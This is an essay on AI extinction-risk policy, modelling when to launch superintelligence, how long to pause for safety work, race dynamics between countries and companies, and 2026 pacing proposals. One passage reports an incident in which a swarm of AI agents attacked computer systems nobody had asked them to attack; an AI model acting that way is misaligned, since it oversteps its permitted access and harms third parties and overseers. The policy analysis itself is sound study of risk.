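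The second premise is known as instrumental convergence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objects that such reasoning is too theoretical, and that people who work with AI systems every day know how often neat stories about them turn out to be wrong. Häggström answers that Amodei should say which step fails and why. Amodei's objection is a good reason to avoid certainty in either direction, but it doesn't show that the risk is low, since reassuring stories can also turn out to be wrong.

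If the risk is 99%, a ban is better by Bostrom's calculation, because a 1% chance of 1,400 years is worth only 14 years, less than the 40 years people already have. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore reach their conclusion without counting future people or considering consent, though this requires them to be very confident of extinction. A reader who gives each of the three premises a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the risk of extinction at 73%. At that risk, launching is better by the simple calculation, but someone with a γ of 0.8, or someone who expects only 20 extra years, should still refuse.

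Yudkowsky and Soares also don't want humanity to give up superintelligence forever. Their proposed treaty has no end date, but they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and suggest that genetically enhanced geniuses could help make it safe. They disagree with Bostrom partly about how much the risk would fall during that delay, and comparing only building it now with never building it leaves that question out.

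Many people who want a moratorium think the risk is closer to one in ten. If they also believed that superintelligence would otherwise give everyone 1,400 good years, risk aversion could hardly explain their view. They would need a risk aversion of about γ = 0.97 in Bostrom's formula, and someone that cautious would refuse a coin toss between death and a billion years of life. They are more likely to doubt the 1,400 years, to care about people not yet born, or to think that no company has the right to take the risk on everyone's behalf. To change their minds, someone would have to address those reasons, and a lower risk estimate might not be enough.

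## How long to wait for safety work

A government that thinks superintelligence is too dangerous today can wait while researchers make it safer, then launch it later. But during the wait, people will die before the benefits arrive, and a war or pandemic could end humanity.

Let p be the probability that launching superintelligence now would kill everyone, and let m be the share of the benefit that a year of waiting destroys. The launch succeeds with probability 1 − p, so another year's wait costs m(1 − p). Waiting is worthwhile as long as

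yearly fall in p > m(1 − p)

If safety work removes a proportion g of the remaining risk each year, p falls by g × p. The two sides are equal when the risk reaches

p* = m/(g + m)

The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to p*. If it starts below that level, there is no reason to wait.

For example, suppose the risk starts at 50% and shrinks by a tenth of its current level each year. For someone who counts only people now alive, m is the chance that a person dies in a given year, which is about 2.5% if people have 40 years left on average. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by about five percentage points and loses only 1.25 points to deaths during the wait, so waiting is well worth it. After about nine years, the risk is down to 20% and another year would gain two points and lose two, so it is time to launch.

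Someone who counts all future people worries less about deaths during the wait, because far more people could live later. The main danger of waiting is that something else causes extinction before superintelligence can help prevent it. If the chance of this is 0.1% a year, the figure in the Stern Review, they should launch superintelligence once its risk has fallen to about 1%, after about 39 years.

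| Launch | Risk at launch | Chance that a person now alive sees a successful launch | Chance that humanity survives until then and through the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After 9 years | 20% | 64% | 79% |
| After 39 years | 1% | 37% | 95% |

The 39-year wait is the best of the three for humanity and the worst for people now alive, most of whom would die before it ended.

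The version with a background extinction hazard matches a model Binder published in 2021. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the yearly percentage increase in the chance of success equals the yearly background risk. A background hazard also limits Bostrom's 2003 claim that reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. If something else has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone each year, the same reduction is worth a delay of only about ten years.

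The starting risk affects the two groups very differently. The table keeps g at 10%.

| Risk if launched now | Wait if only people now alive count | Wait if all future people count |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | About a month |
| 10% | None | 23 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 39 years |
| 99% | 16 years | 46 years |

Two people who share Evan Hubinger's estimate of at least 10% could therefore disagree about whether to delay. If both put the risk at exactly 10%, one would launch immediately and the other would wait more than two decades, only because they disagree about whether future people count. At 1%, they would hardly disagree about the delay.

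Nobody has measured g, and it depends on what people do during the wait. Waiting achieves nothing if nobody works on safety in the meantime. More funding for safety research can make a launch both earlier and safer. If it doubled g to 20%, someone who counts only people now alive would wait seven and a half years instead of nine and launch at a risk of 11% instead of 20%.

The risk is also unlikely to keep falling by the same proportion for 39 years, because researchers tend to solve the easier problems first. The general rule still applies if progress slows. Someone who counts all future people should stop waiting when another year would lower the risk by less than about 0.1 percentage points. For someone who counts only people now alive, the threshold is about two percentage points per year.

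### Waiting times in Bostrom's models

The short rule leaves out the years people live before the launch. Bostrom includes them, but they make little difference if success brings 1,400 more years of life. By waiting a year, people gain up to one year of ordinary life if the launch then fails, but lose 2.5% (35 years) of the long life they would get if it succeeds. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom finds a best wait of 9.4 years, almost the same as the rule gives.

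The years before launch matter much more if superintelligence helps less. If it would only extend remaining life from 40 years to 60, the 2.5% is worth 1.5 years instead of 35. Bostrom's formula then gives a wait of about 19.5 years, when the risk at launch is 6%.

The table below starts from a risk of 50% and adds his other considerations one at a time, so each column keeps the assumptions of the columns to its left. The last column uses his middle value for how fast extra years lose value (γ = 0.26).

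| Yearly fall in the risk | Basic model | Future years discounted by 3% | Life twice as good after launch | Extra years worth less and less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

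When safety work is very productive, the job is soon done. When it is very unproductive, waiting buys too little safety to be worth the deaths. The longest waits come in between, and mostly when the starting risk is high. (One of Bostrom's long waits seems to be longer than he reports. For a risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, his table for the basic model lists 14.3 years, but his formula gives about 31.)

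Discounting lengthens the wait because it removes most of the value of a 1,400-year life. But if life after the launch would be much better than it is now, someone who discounts the future also wants that better life to start soon. If the improvement is large enough, a higher discount rate shortens the wait.

Bostrom's waits are probably too short for another reason. He assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, but 62 million deaths a year among eight billion people is only about 0.8%. At that rate, following the short rule would mean launching after about 19 years, at a risk of 7%. That is too long, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they grow older. The best wait under his other assumptions should therefore be between nine and 19 years.

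### People who can't wait

An average hides large differences between people of different ages. Under the short rule, with the same 50% starting risk and 10% progress, an 80-year-old with eight years left has an m of 12.5% and should want a launch at any risk below about 56%. The risk is already below that, so they should want a launch now. A 20-year-old with 60 years left should want to wait about twelve and a half years, until the risk falls to 14%.

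Bostrom argues that a policy which gives extra weight to the worst-off should favour an earlier launch, since many sick or poor people will not live to benefit from a later, safer one. He notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

This argument holds only if the benefits reach the people it is meant to help. If a cure for ageing took 20 years to get from rich countries to poor ones, a launch nine years earlier would do nothing for a poor person with ten years left, but a failed launch would still kill them. The argument also reverses if a full life is about 70 years. The young would then be the worst-off, since they haven't had their 70 years, and they have the most to gain from a delay.

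### A pause once capable systems exist

Safety work may be much more productive once researchers have the system they are trying to make safe. They can then test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research, whereas before they can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Bostrom therefore treats the time before AGI is available separately from any deliberate pause between having it and launching it.

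In one scenario, AGI is available now. The risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for 3.6 months, then 25% for a year, then 5% for five years, and 2% after that. The first two periods cut the risk almost in half. If the risk starts at 20% or 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, ending when the fast progress does. If it starts at 5%, 3.6 months is enough, and at 80% or more the best pause is 6.3 years.

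Bostrom also considers the case where people can bring AGI forward. If AGI would otherwise arrive in five years, and safety research lowers the risk by 5% a year until then, the best plan for a starting risk of 20% or 50% is to build AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarizes this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety research is faster during the pause, so it removes 48% of the risk in those 1.3 years, compared with 23% in the five years of waiting.

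The advice depends heavily on the 70% and 25% figures, which are assumptions. It also assumes that researchers can study the system without being harmed by it. A system that could kill everyone after its launch may be able to do so from inside the laboratory, in which case delaying the launch would not remove the danger. People who hurry now because they plan to pause later must also be able to pause, which is much harder if rivals are close behind.

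A pause can backfire in other ways. Bostrom points out that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help more. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI could advance explosively when it ends. The pause might also never end, because the people in charge are usually neither very old nor very ill and may be content to wait a few more decades, as may their successors.

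The best length for a pause also depends on how dangerous the world is during it. AI systems just short of AGI could help people make biological weapons, which would be a reason to keep the pause short. But if ordinary medicine had already stopped ageing, the best pause in the first scenario would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.3 years for a starting risk of 50%, and to almost 15 years with a discount rate of 1.5%.

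People can take a breakthrough in slowing ageing into account before it happens. Bostrom calculates that if they became confident that medicine would slow ageing by 90% within five years, they could postpone AGI for 50 years and face a lower total risk of death during the delay than they would in ten years at today's mortality rates. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although few things would change his waiting times more.

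### A point of risk for every year saved

Some people use a simpler rule, which is to slow AI only if each year of delay lowers the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. Someone who counts only people now alive should accept a rule close to this one, because almost 1% of them die each year.

One objection to this rule is that it would probably destroy humanity if people kept following it. A society that accepts a 1% chance of extinction for every year of progress it gains has a 37% chance of lasting a century. Each gamble may seem reasonable to the people who accept it, but they expose later generations, whose interests they leave out, to the same danger.

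The objection is strong against a general policy towards new technology but weaker against a single decision about superintelligence. Someone who wants people now alive to live for a thousand years would accept one large risk to cure ageing. They would then become extremely cautious, because almost nobody would be dying and a year's delay would do very little harm. The rule leads to repeated risks only if other technologies after AI offer similar benefits at a similar risk.

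The one-point rule can also support a long delay. If ten years of work would lower the risk of extinction from 30% to 10%, the risk would fall by an average of two points a year, and even someone who ignores future generations should wait. Many disputes about a pause are therefore about how much it would reduce the risk, and people who disagree about how much future generations matter can still agree on a delay of several years.

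### Whether faster progress can be safer

The danger from waiting to launch superintelligence is mostly a state risk, which grows with the length of exposure, while the danger from the launch itself is mostly a step risk, which launching sooner doesn't by itself reduce.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that AI probably carries the largest step risk of any technology, so delaying it by a year could lower the total risk even if other dangerous technologies keep advancing. A delay of hundreds of years would probably be a mistake, because alignment research would eventually run into diminishing returns and someone might invent another dangerous technology, such as self-replicating nanotechnology, before a superintelligence existed to help control it.

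Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give a more general reason to hurry. They assume that each level of technology has its own hazard, so the total danger depends on how long humanity stays at each level:

total risk = sum over all levels of (yearly hazard × years spent there)

The chance of surviving a dangerous period is e raised to minus the total hazard, which is the yearly hazard added up over the period and can exceed one. If the period lasts a century and the hazard is 0.2% a year, the total is 0.2 and the chance of survival is 82%. If progress is twice as fast and the yearly hazard is the same, the period lasts 50 years and the chance rises to 90%. Faster progress may raise next year's hazard, because humanity reaches the most dangerous levels sooner, but humanity also leaves them sooner.

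Stopping at today's level of technology would be fatal in the long run, because any constant hazard eventually leads to catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard might be much lower at first, but people would live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again. If the world were set back enough times, one of those repeats would presumably end in disaster.

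Faster progress helps only if humanity is in a time of perils that will end. Otherwise humanity eventually dies out however fast progress is, and faster progress may only make that happen sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect safety to improve because richer people will give up more consumption for it, as in Jones's model. The hazard then rises before it falls, as some kinds of pollution have in growing economies. In their model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the value of extra consumption declines fast enough as people get richer (a curvature above 1, in Jones's terms).

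In their example, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years. Under these assumptions, humanity has a 65% chance of surviving for good. A sudden jump ahead by ten years of progress raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

That gain is small compared with common estimates of AI risk. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year acceleration does more harm than good if it adds more than about 1.1 percentage points to the one-time risk from AI. So someone who thinks ten more years of safety work would cut the risk from 10% to 5% should still prefer to wait.

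Trammell and Aschenbrenner also state that their argument depends on acceleration speeding up everything that affects the risk, including protection. In their example, dangerous technology speeds up while protection improves only with time, and the chance of survival can fall to zero. AI could easily be such a case. Companies can buy more chips quickly, but research on how to control the resulting systems may take years, however much money is spent on it. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, which discusses an earlier version of the argument, includes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that the work of building unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than the work of building safe AI.

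Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider an objection based on Bostrom's analogy, in which inventing things is like drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one that destroys civilisation. Drawing faster doesn't change which balls are in the urn, so speed would not affect the overall risk. They accept this if each experiment carries the same risk however many others happen at once. If running many experiments together makes each of them more dangerous, speed adds to the risk.

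*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a newer version of the paper, concludes that the rate of technological growth which minimises risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". The business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) goes too far in treating this as a refutation of calls to pause and claiming that slowing progress usually makes civilisation less safe. The best rate could be above zero but lower than today's, and frontier AI could be slowed for a few years without stopping all technology. A government could delay superintelligence, the largest step, while speeding up vaccines, pathogen detection and safety research, which would shorten the exposure to other dangers.

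### Waiting in order to learn

Waiting can help by giving safety work time to lower the risk. It can also help if the risk stays the same, because people may find out how large it is. Bostrom models this learning with a government that considers initial risks of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% equally likely. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 10% risk passes nine times out of ten and one with a 20% risk passes eight, so a single test barely distinguishes them, but repeated failures do identify very dangerous systems.

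With these tests, the government doesn't have to fix a launch date in advance. In the scenario where AGI is available now, the government launches after 1.4 years on average if the initial risk was really 1%, and after 8.9 years if it was 99%. Without tests, it would wait 3.9 years in every case. The tests lengthen the average wait to about five years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another scenario, where later safety work is faster, they shorten the average wait by two years and raise the average risk slightly. Better information can therefore be a reason to launch sooner, but it helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

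Learning about a technology before deploying it is most valuable when the possible harm is irreversible, and extinction is the clearest case of irreversible harm. Suppose a hypothetical technology has an 80% chance of bringing a benefit of 100 and a 20% chance of causing a harm of 300. Deploying it now is worth 20 on average. If society could find out which kind it is by waiting a year, and the delay reduced the benefit by 5, waiting would be worth 76, because society would never deploy the harmful kind. But if people could withdraw a harmful technology after losing only 10, deploying it immediately would be worth 78, which is better than waiting.

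The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied how slowly society should adopt a risky technology when, as in this example, information about it arrives with time. Sometimes, however, people learn about a technology only by using it. If the only way to learn about the invented technology were a year's trial at a tenth of full scale, the trial would be worth about 70, still far more than deploying everything at once. For superintelligence, a trial helps only if the small version shows the same dangers as the large one and can't itself cause a catastrophe. METR judged that Anthropic's July models were low-risk mainly because they were too weak to do great harm, which is a reason to doubt that the small version would show the same dangers.

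### An adaptive speed limit

The company that builds the technology may not want to wait even when waiting would benefit society. If bankruptcy limits its loss to 10 and other people bear the rest of the harm, it expects 78 from deploying now and 76 from waiting a year. It would therefore deploy immediately, although waiting is worth 56 more to society.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study how a government should regulate such a company when both can learn by waiting and by doing. The company may know more than the government, and the government doesn't know how the company learns or exactly how much it cares about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. At each date the government caps how far the company may develop or deploy the technology, and it sets the next cap as new evidence comes in. The company pays no tax or penalty as long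 as it stays below the cap.

They prove that no other policy gives society a better result in the worst case. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If the company knows nothing that the government doesn't, the government can do no better than choose the path itself, using all the evidence it has.
2. So no policy can guarantee more than that path is worth.
3. The government sets the cap to follow that path, which prevents the company from going any faster.
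4. If the company chooses to go slower, it must have learned something worrying or want to keep the option of stopping. Since it is at least as willing to take risks as society is, a slowdown that is good for the company is good for society too.
5. So the company's private knowledge can only improve on the guarantee.

The fourth step is the hardest to prove, and it fails if a company is slow for reasons unrelated to the risk, such as poor management. In the model, the company's payoff always rises and falls with society's.

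They also prove that, if the technology can take only a finite number of levels, this is the only policy among those with the best guarantee that the government would never have reason to replace partway through. That matters because a company that expects the rules to change has an incentive to influence the change, for example by rushing ahead so that a strict cap no longer makes sense.

The results still hold if waiting also gives people time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo let a harmful technology become harmless at some rate, which may be lower when the technology is already widespread. Their model is then close to the waiting rule, except that the government controls the whole path instead of choosing one launch date. In practice, the government might let companies double the computing power they use for training each year, and freeze that limit after a failed safety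 test.

A policy that guards against the worst case is not necessarily the best on average, and a government can't use the proof to work out how fast is too fast. The cap still depends on how likely the technology is to be dangerous and how much people would lose from a delay. Someone who counts only people alive now would raise it sooner than someone who counts future generations. The government must also be able to measure the systems' capabilities and enforce the cap on every developer that matters, including those abroad.

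## Slowing down when rivals may not

A country that slows its own AI companies takes on all the disadvantages of the delay, while every country benefits from any fall in the risk of extinction. If a rival country doesn't slow down, the risk may not fall at all, because the rival's system could also kill everyone. So a delay that would be best for the world can still be a mistake for one country to attempt alone, and companies face the same problem.

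### The race as a game

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models AI development as a game between two countries that each choose to pause or race. If both pause, nothing changes. Otherwise, one of them builds superintelligence, which may kill everyone. If people survive, the winner gains as much as the loser loses. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

For illustration, let winning be worth 10, losing −10 and extinction −90. One country can then expect these payoffs:

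| This country | Rival | If the risk is 5% | If the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Pauses | 5 | −10 |
| Races | Races | −4.5 | −18 |
| Pauses | Races | −14 | −26 |

At a 5% risk, racing is better whatever the rival does, although both countries would prefer a joint pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and only an enforceable agreement would get both to pause. At 20%, a country that expects its rival to pause should pause too. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, and each country mainly needs assurance that the other will keep its word. With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt at a risk of 10%. If winning were worth 90, perhaps because a leader hoped superintelligence would stop ageing, this would happen at 50%.

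If the rival races, racing is the better choice at either level of risk, because pausing doesn't prevent extinction and only ensures that the rival wins. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result about when to deploy AI. The risk of catastrophe enters every player's payoff, so it cancels out and deters nobody. This reasoning assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If two projects are more likely to produce a lethal system than one, pausing can be right even if the rival keeps racing.

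Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives an example in which extinction is 50% likely if one's own country builds superintelligence first, 60% likely if the rival does, and 10% likely if neither rushes. Rushing and winning lowers the risk by 10 percentage points if the rival also rushes, but raises it by 40 if the rival waits. Someone who cared only about avoiding extinction, and was sure their country would win, should therefore favor rushing only if they thought the rival was more than 80% likely to rush. Carlsmith warns that assuming the worst about a rival can be self-fulfilling.

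The countries may also disagree about the risk. If one puts it at 20% and the other at 5%, the second will race no matter what the first does. The first country would then gain more from changing its rival's mind than from showing restraint.

### Competition between companies

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more companies compete, each devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Beyond a critical market size, companies keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions in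 the race.

The model is also a reason to be careful about restricting computing power. In the model, extra resources always bring AGI forward, but when there are few companies they can also make it safer, because each company can do more safety work. Its results support having fewer, better-resourced companies, credible promises to go slowly, and in some cases a cautious public project.

An earlier model by Polborn (2025) gives the opposite result about the number of players. The most reckless player still determines how much danger everyone accepts, but adding players reduces the recklessness. One economist worked on both models, so the results differ because of the assumptions. Neither model alone is a good enough reason for a government to merge AI companies.

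*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high. In the model, a slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden.

### Spending a lead on safety

A country that is ahead can use its lead to slow down without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that if American progress stopped, China would need about a year to catch up, longer than the current lead, because much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms.

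In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) examines whether a regulator could promise both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay AI by no more than 12 months. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control, which need not kill everyone. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. With the 12-month delay, the regulator has at most 30 months.

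Whether both promises are possible depends on how productive safety research is:

1. Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous per month as the cap allows.
2. Researchers would therefore have to halve the danger almost six times.
3. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes, or about 17 months altogether.
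4. If research is less than 0.57 times as productive as that, it takes more than 30 months, and no policy can keep both promises.

Gan also describes a policy that works if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. The lab spends the first year entirely on safety and then follows its original development path. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so development needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. At the minimum productivity of 0.69, this policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, another version of the policy also leaves an 8% risk, but customers lose only 4.1%.

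The 18 months, the 75% and the year's lead are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. Gan derives the assumed productivity of safety research from the group's judgement that strict safety rules could lower the risk to about 40%. The 0.57 and 0.69 bounds stay the same at a lower starting risk if the regulator lowers the cap in proportion, so even someone who puts the risk at 10% needs to know how productive safety research is. If that research achieves nothing, slowing down can do harm, because people live with dangerous models for longer. A rule that limits capability research to 7.7% of computing power would then raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points.

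### How long a joint pause can last

That model treats the rival as a deadline. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the rival directly, and its results are less encouraging for a country that acts alone. If the rival races, a monthly risk cap on the leading country raises the worldwide risk of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, which gives the rival time to catch up with systems that are less protected. If the leader instead pauses for a year to do safety research, the risk falls to 29%, but this assumes that all danger ends once the first country finishes. If the rival's project stays dangerous until it finishes too, the risk is 94%.

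A joint pause would be better for both countries than a race, but each is tempted to cheat. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances while the other pauses, the cheat gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Even imperfect inspections can remove the temptation. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. A 32% chance of discovery is enough, because the cheat then expects 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as from keeping the agreement.

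The pause gets harder to sustain over time because both countries keep adding chips. A rival that cheats at the start needs 12 months to catch up, but one that cheats after two years needs only 5.7 months. Inspectors therefore have to detect cheating faster, which costs more, and eventually a country would rather race than pay for the inspections.

| Terms of a planned 36-month pause | Countries can sustain it until |
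|---|---|
| Gan's main example | Month 18.9 |
| Both also commit to the same safety research, with checks | Month 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| The rival is six months behind but has equal computing power | Never |

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates matter less than the factors that change them. The example also assumes that passing the leader is valuable in itself. Even if the leader waited the full 36 months while the rival cheated, the leader would still reach the final level of AI first. A rival that cares only about who finishes first would therefore have much less reason to cheat.

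A higher risk can make an agreement harder to keep. When Gan uses the 75% estimate, the leader would at first rather let the rival cheat than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. The pause then holds only from month 6.1, when safety research has made a race less deadly, to month 10.4. With a full-speed risk of 25%, the threat is credible immediately, but a pause is only slightly better than racing, so the countries stop paying for inspections almost immediately.

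### The proposals of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the July open letter in which more than 1,000 AI company employees asked for tools to slow AI, according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief. The AI Futures Project responded within days with four ways to slow American companies:

| Option | Example | What inspectors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves customers | That nobody trains stronger models |
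| Minimum shares | 70% of computing power for customers, 25% for published safety research | How companies use computing power |
| Older models for AI research | Only models at least nine months old | Which models do the research |
| Risk cap | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself |

It recommended starting with the simplest option and working towards the risk cap, using only one of the two options in between. Even a 1% monthly cap is extremely lenient by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. By December the group had argued publicly against relying on risk assessments for now. It preferred limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research, because counting chips leaves less room for disagreement than assessing risk.

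Under its longer plan, Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. The five-year pause is much longer than the one in Gan's example, so it would probably need cheaper inspections or slower growth in computing power. The group also proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's computing power if the agreement collapses.

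Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a slowdown but opposes a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and points to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He proposes three steps: outside evaluators with the access of employees, coordination among democratic countries and their companies, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added principles for legislation, including a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company can use a much stronger model to improve its successors.

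In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the waiting period but estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate with China. They would resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

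The disagreement is largely about the number required for Gan's first model. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it would take many years, which is longer than the American lead allows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

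### What companies have actually done

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when its safety measures fell behind. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on. Nine months later, the company did slow down a little, postponing pretraining (the first main stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported the delay, and StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the details.

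Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project's forecasters estimate that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks their model slightly underestimates the effect. Both assessments could be right, because Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead while the world benefits little.

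Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses new models for AI research. If it kept this up through the fastest period of progress, the forecasters would expect the automation of AI research to come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. These steps could matter more as a signal to rivals. In a stag hunt, seeing one company accept a disadvantage makes it more reasonable for the others to slow down too, and outside evaluators can confirm that the company keeps its word.

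A joint slowdown by several companies also faces legal obstacles. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. If a government imposed the same limits on every company by law, the companies would not need a private deal.

### Pauses that backfire

Bostrom lists other ways a pause could do harm, besides lost credibility and hardware overhang (computing power that builds up during a pause and lets AI advance suddenly afterwards). AI work could move to less careful countries or companies, and enforcing the pause could require strong state control.

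Moving the work elsewhere is difficult for now, because the most capable AI depends on large numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain. Overhang is harder to judge. In Gan's first model, a year's pause at the start lowers the risk by almost five percentage points even if researchers learn nothing, because the lab later passes through the dangerous stages more quickly. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk. These results assume that doubling the speed of progress only doubles the danger per month. If it more than doubles the danger, even an early pause could raise the risk.

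The most serious objection to a long international pause is the state control it could involve. Carlsmith shares this concern, and worries that an organisation able to stop AI development everywhere might hold too much power. He also fears that restraint could let authoritarian governments gain ground or provoke a backlash. He still thinks societies should "build the brakes", so that they can slow AI if they find that survival requires it. He argues that anyone who accepts that survival could require a slowdown should have a better plan for that situation than letting everyone die.

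The argument holds even at fairly low estimates of risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance of discovering in the next few years that full-speed development carries a 50% risk of extinction, and that a joint slowdown would cut this to 10%. Being able to slow down would lower today's total risk by four percentage points, and nobody would have to slow down if the evidence were reassuring.

This answers Bostrom's worry about lost credibility better than his worry about state control. A government can test inspections and publish safety research without declaring an emergency, so it doesn't lose credibility if no disaster comes. But inspectors who can find every large computer could also help a government that wants to control AI for itself. Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic regulation, which can use existing institutions. He would make it illegal for a company to take large risks with everyone's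 lives unless a neutral third party had certified that it met clear safety standards.

### Campaigning, joining a lab or refusing to

A person's estimate of the risk affects what they should campaign for governments to do about pausing AI. In the table of payoffs, at risk estimates of both 5% and 20%, a joint pause is better than a race, and a pause by one country against a determined rival is worse. People with quite different estimates can therefore support inspections and talks. Someone who wants their country to pause without an agreement needs to believe that others will follow, that each extra competitor adds danger, or that taking part is wrong. The table leaves out the benefits of AI, and someone who expects large benefits and puts the risk at 0.38% may not want even a joint pause.

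For people with technical skills, the harder choice is whether to work at an AI company. Amodei argues that a careful company can start a "race to the top". He asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. He admits that a leading company also speeds up the whole field.

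Suppose that without a careful company the risk of extinction is 10%. The careful company has a one in four chance of building superintelligence first, and would halve the risk if it did. If its presence doesn't change how the other companies behave, it lowers the overall risk to 8.75%. But if competition from it makes everyone hurry, and this raises the risk by a fifth whoever builds superintelligence first, the overall risk is 10.5%, which is higher than it would be without the company. The company reduces the overall risk only if the added competition raises the risk by less than about 14%.

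Doubling every risk in this example would double the gain or loss, but wouldn't turn a gain into a loss or a loss into a gain. A higher estimate therefore makes the choice more important but doesn't settle it. Extreme estimates have more effect on which choice is better. If the risk is tiny, even a job that makes models more capable may do good by bringing cures sooner. If nobody can make superintelligence safe with present methods, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe, a careful company can't halve the risk, and helping it compete only brings the disaster sooner.

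In between, the role matters a great deal. A company that can't hire one applicant will usually hire another, so refusing a job matters only as far as the two applicants differ. A worried person who turns down a security or evaluation job may leave it to someone less careful. Turning down a job improving models slows the company slightly if the applicant is unusually good at it. People inside a company can also put pressure on it, as the signatories of the July letter did.

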